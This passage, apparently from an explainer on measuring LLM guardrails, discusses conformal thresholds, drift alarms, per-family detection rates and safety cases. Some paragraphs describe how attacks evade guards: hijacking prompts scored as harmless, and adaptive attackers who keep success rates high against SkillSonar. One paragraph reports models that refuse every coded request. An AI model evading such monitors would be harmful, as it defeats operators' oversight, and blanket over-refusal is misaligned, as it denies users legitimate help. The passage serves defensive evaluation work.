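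The guarantee is an average over all messages, which is a serious weakness when harm is rare. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, the sets could leave out the true label of every harmful message and still be right 99.9% of the time. The operator can fix this by running the procedure separately for each label, but that again requires enough examples of every harm.

When an agent takes several guarded steps in a row, each step also needs a smaller error rate to keep the same overall limit. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studies software that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the variant of an attack. If each step leaves out the true label at most 5% of the time, the two together fail at most 10% of the time, whether or not their errors are related. Splitting the same 10% limit evenly across 20 steps would allow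 only 0.5% per step. The total can be lower if the same inputs are hard at every step, but Li found an average correlation between the two steps' errors of 0.58 on one dataset and 0.01 on another, so an operator can't safely assume either value for a new service.

### What an empty set reveals

Li also tested what happens when the traffic changes. Six language models learned to sort network traffic into five categories, using data from one of two collections. Li chose each model's threshold using the collection it had learned from, then tested the model on 2,000 samples from the other. In all twelve tests, none of the sets of predicted labels contained the true label, and between 95.7% and 100% of the sets were empty.

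Some of the models were still fairly accurate. Llama 3 ranked the right category first for 77% of samples in one test, yet all of its sets were empty. Its confidence on familiar traffic had been so high that its threshold admitted only labels with a probability of at least 98.6%, and on the new traffic it never gave the correct label a probability that high.

Empty sets are useful as an alarm because the operator can count them without knowing the true labels. About 4% of the sets were empty on familiar traffic, so a jump to 96% or more is obvious. The right response is to collect new calibration data rather than add reviewers, because without recalibration almost every message would go to review.

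This was a very large change in traffic, and the study doesn't show how well the method detects a small one. The method also can't expose an attack that the model classifies as harmless with high confidence. If the only labels are "attack" and "harmless", a hidden hijacking attack that Prompt Guard scores near zero would get a set containing only "harmless", and no reviewer would see it unless the threshold was extremely strict.

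*C-SafeGen* (2026) applies guarantees to a chatbot's replies by combining a guard model with a method for certifying the risk of unsafe output. The guard scores each claim as the chatbot writes it, and the system can regenerate a claim if its score exceeds a threshold. Because the system can rewrite a claim instead of refusing to answer, a false alarm may require only some extra computing. The guarantee still has to be based on examples that resemble live traffic.

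### What to report about a guardrail

An operator who keeps one score can still publish several figures about it. The most useful are the true positive rate for each attack family at a stated false positive rate, such as 1%, the false positive rate on real traffic, and the guardrail's confidence scores on the attacks it missed.

| Attack family | Attacks tested | TPR | Confidence of misses (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
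| A | 200 | 95% | 0.60 |
| B | 50 | 20% | 0.99 |

The two TPRs show where the guardrail is weak, and S helps show how to fix it. The missed attacks in family A scored 0.40 on average, so a slightly lower threshold would probably catch some of them. Those in family B averaged 0.01, and a threshold low enough to catch them would probably flag many harmless messages. The report also has to include the threshold, which limits how low S can be, and the number of attacks. With only 50 attacks, the margin of error on a TPR of 20% is about 11 percentage points.

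A guard can reduce some types of attack much more than others, even after attackers adapt. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tested SkillSonar, a guard for AI agents, by letting an automated attacker refine its attacks against the finished guard. SkillSonar cut the success rate of one family of attacks, on privacy and data flow, from 43.3% to 8.3%. For another family, which targeted the integrity of the agent's specifications, the rate fell only from 53.3% to 43.3%.

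Results on harmless messages matter just as much. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) examined how chatbots respond to requests written in a code. Four very different models scored within 0.08 of one another on harmful requests, but their scores on harmless requests covered two-thirds of the possible range. A model that refuses every coded request does very well on a test with only harmful requests, although it may not have recognised any harm. The paper recommends routinely testing both kinds, along with the same requests in plain text.

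Even complete figures for a guardrail don't show how much safer it makes a service. Suppose a chatbot with no guardrail answers 50 of 1,000 harmful requests. The operator adds a guardrail that catches 900 of the 1,000. If it catches the same share of the 50 that the chatbot would answer, five harmful answers remain. But the tricks that fool the chatbot may also fool the guardrail. If it catches only ten of the 50, 40 harmful answers remain, so a guardrail with a TPR of 90% has reduced harmful answers by 20%. Testing the chatbot with and without the guardrail would show how many harmful answers it prevents.

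*SAFESHIELD* (2026) reports such tests on a system for small language models. The system makes four decisions: whether to admit a request, where to send it, whether the evidence supports the answer, and whether to release the answer. Overall safety dropped substantially when the researchers removed parts of the surrounding system. A guard model that passes its own test can therefore perform quite differently depending on how the rest of the service uses its verdict.

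Estimating risk from such results is harder still. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) notes that the field lacks a systematic way to do it, and gives an example argument that safeguards keep risk below a stated level. Such an argument needs facts that no benchmark contains, such as how many people will try to misuse the service and how long they will persist. A poor test result is still informative, because a guardrail that fails against known attacks will probably fail in use, but a good result is less so because it leaves those facts unknown.

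### The case for one score

The operator has to maintain every number that a guardrail adds. Setting a separate threshold for each of ten kinds of harm in each of five languages takes 50 thresholds, and adding a second action, such as a warning, makes it 100. If each of the 50 has an independent 5% chance of being badly wrong, the chance that at least one is badly wrong is 92%. One threshold that the operator checks every week may well protect users better than 50 that nobody has checked since launch.

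A single score can also capture much of the benefit of two. Bedi and colleagues compared their pair of thresholds with a single threshold on the product of the two scores, holding both methods to the same guarantee. The table shows how much of the source text a clinician would have to review.

| Source text | Two thresholds | One threshold on the product |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations between doctors and patients | 29.3% | 30.5% |
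| Hospital stays | 62.0% | 63.3% |
| Radiology reports | 26.4% | 19.1% |
| Records for discharge summaries | 65.7% | 69.7% |
| Biomedical articles | 72.2% | 71.4% |

The single threshold needed less review for two of the five types and at most four percentage points more for the others. This is a medical task with two closely related scores, so the result may not extend to ten different harms. The result is consistent with the design of Constitutional Classifiers++, which also combines two scores into one before deciding.

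Speed is a weaker argument for using a single score. Ten linear probes can read the same internal state as one, and each extra probe adds only another weighted sum. An operator can therefore have separate category scores with almost no extra delay, even if setting ten good thresholds takes a lot of work. A second guard model or a written rationale does take time, and cascades only partly avoid the delay.

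An auditor with a log of single scores can easily check whether each score reached the threshold and whether the guardrail then acted, but can't tell why a message scored 0.7 or whether the operator would have cared about that kind of harm. SAFESHIELD instead records each decision in a trace that an auditor can follow. An operator who prefers to act on one number can do something similar by storing the category scores behind it. If priorities change, the operator can then recompute past decisions with new weights and see which ones would come out differently.
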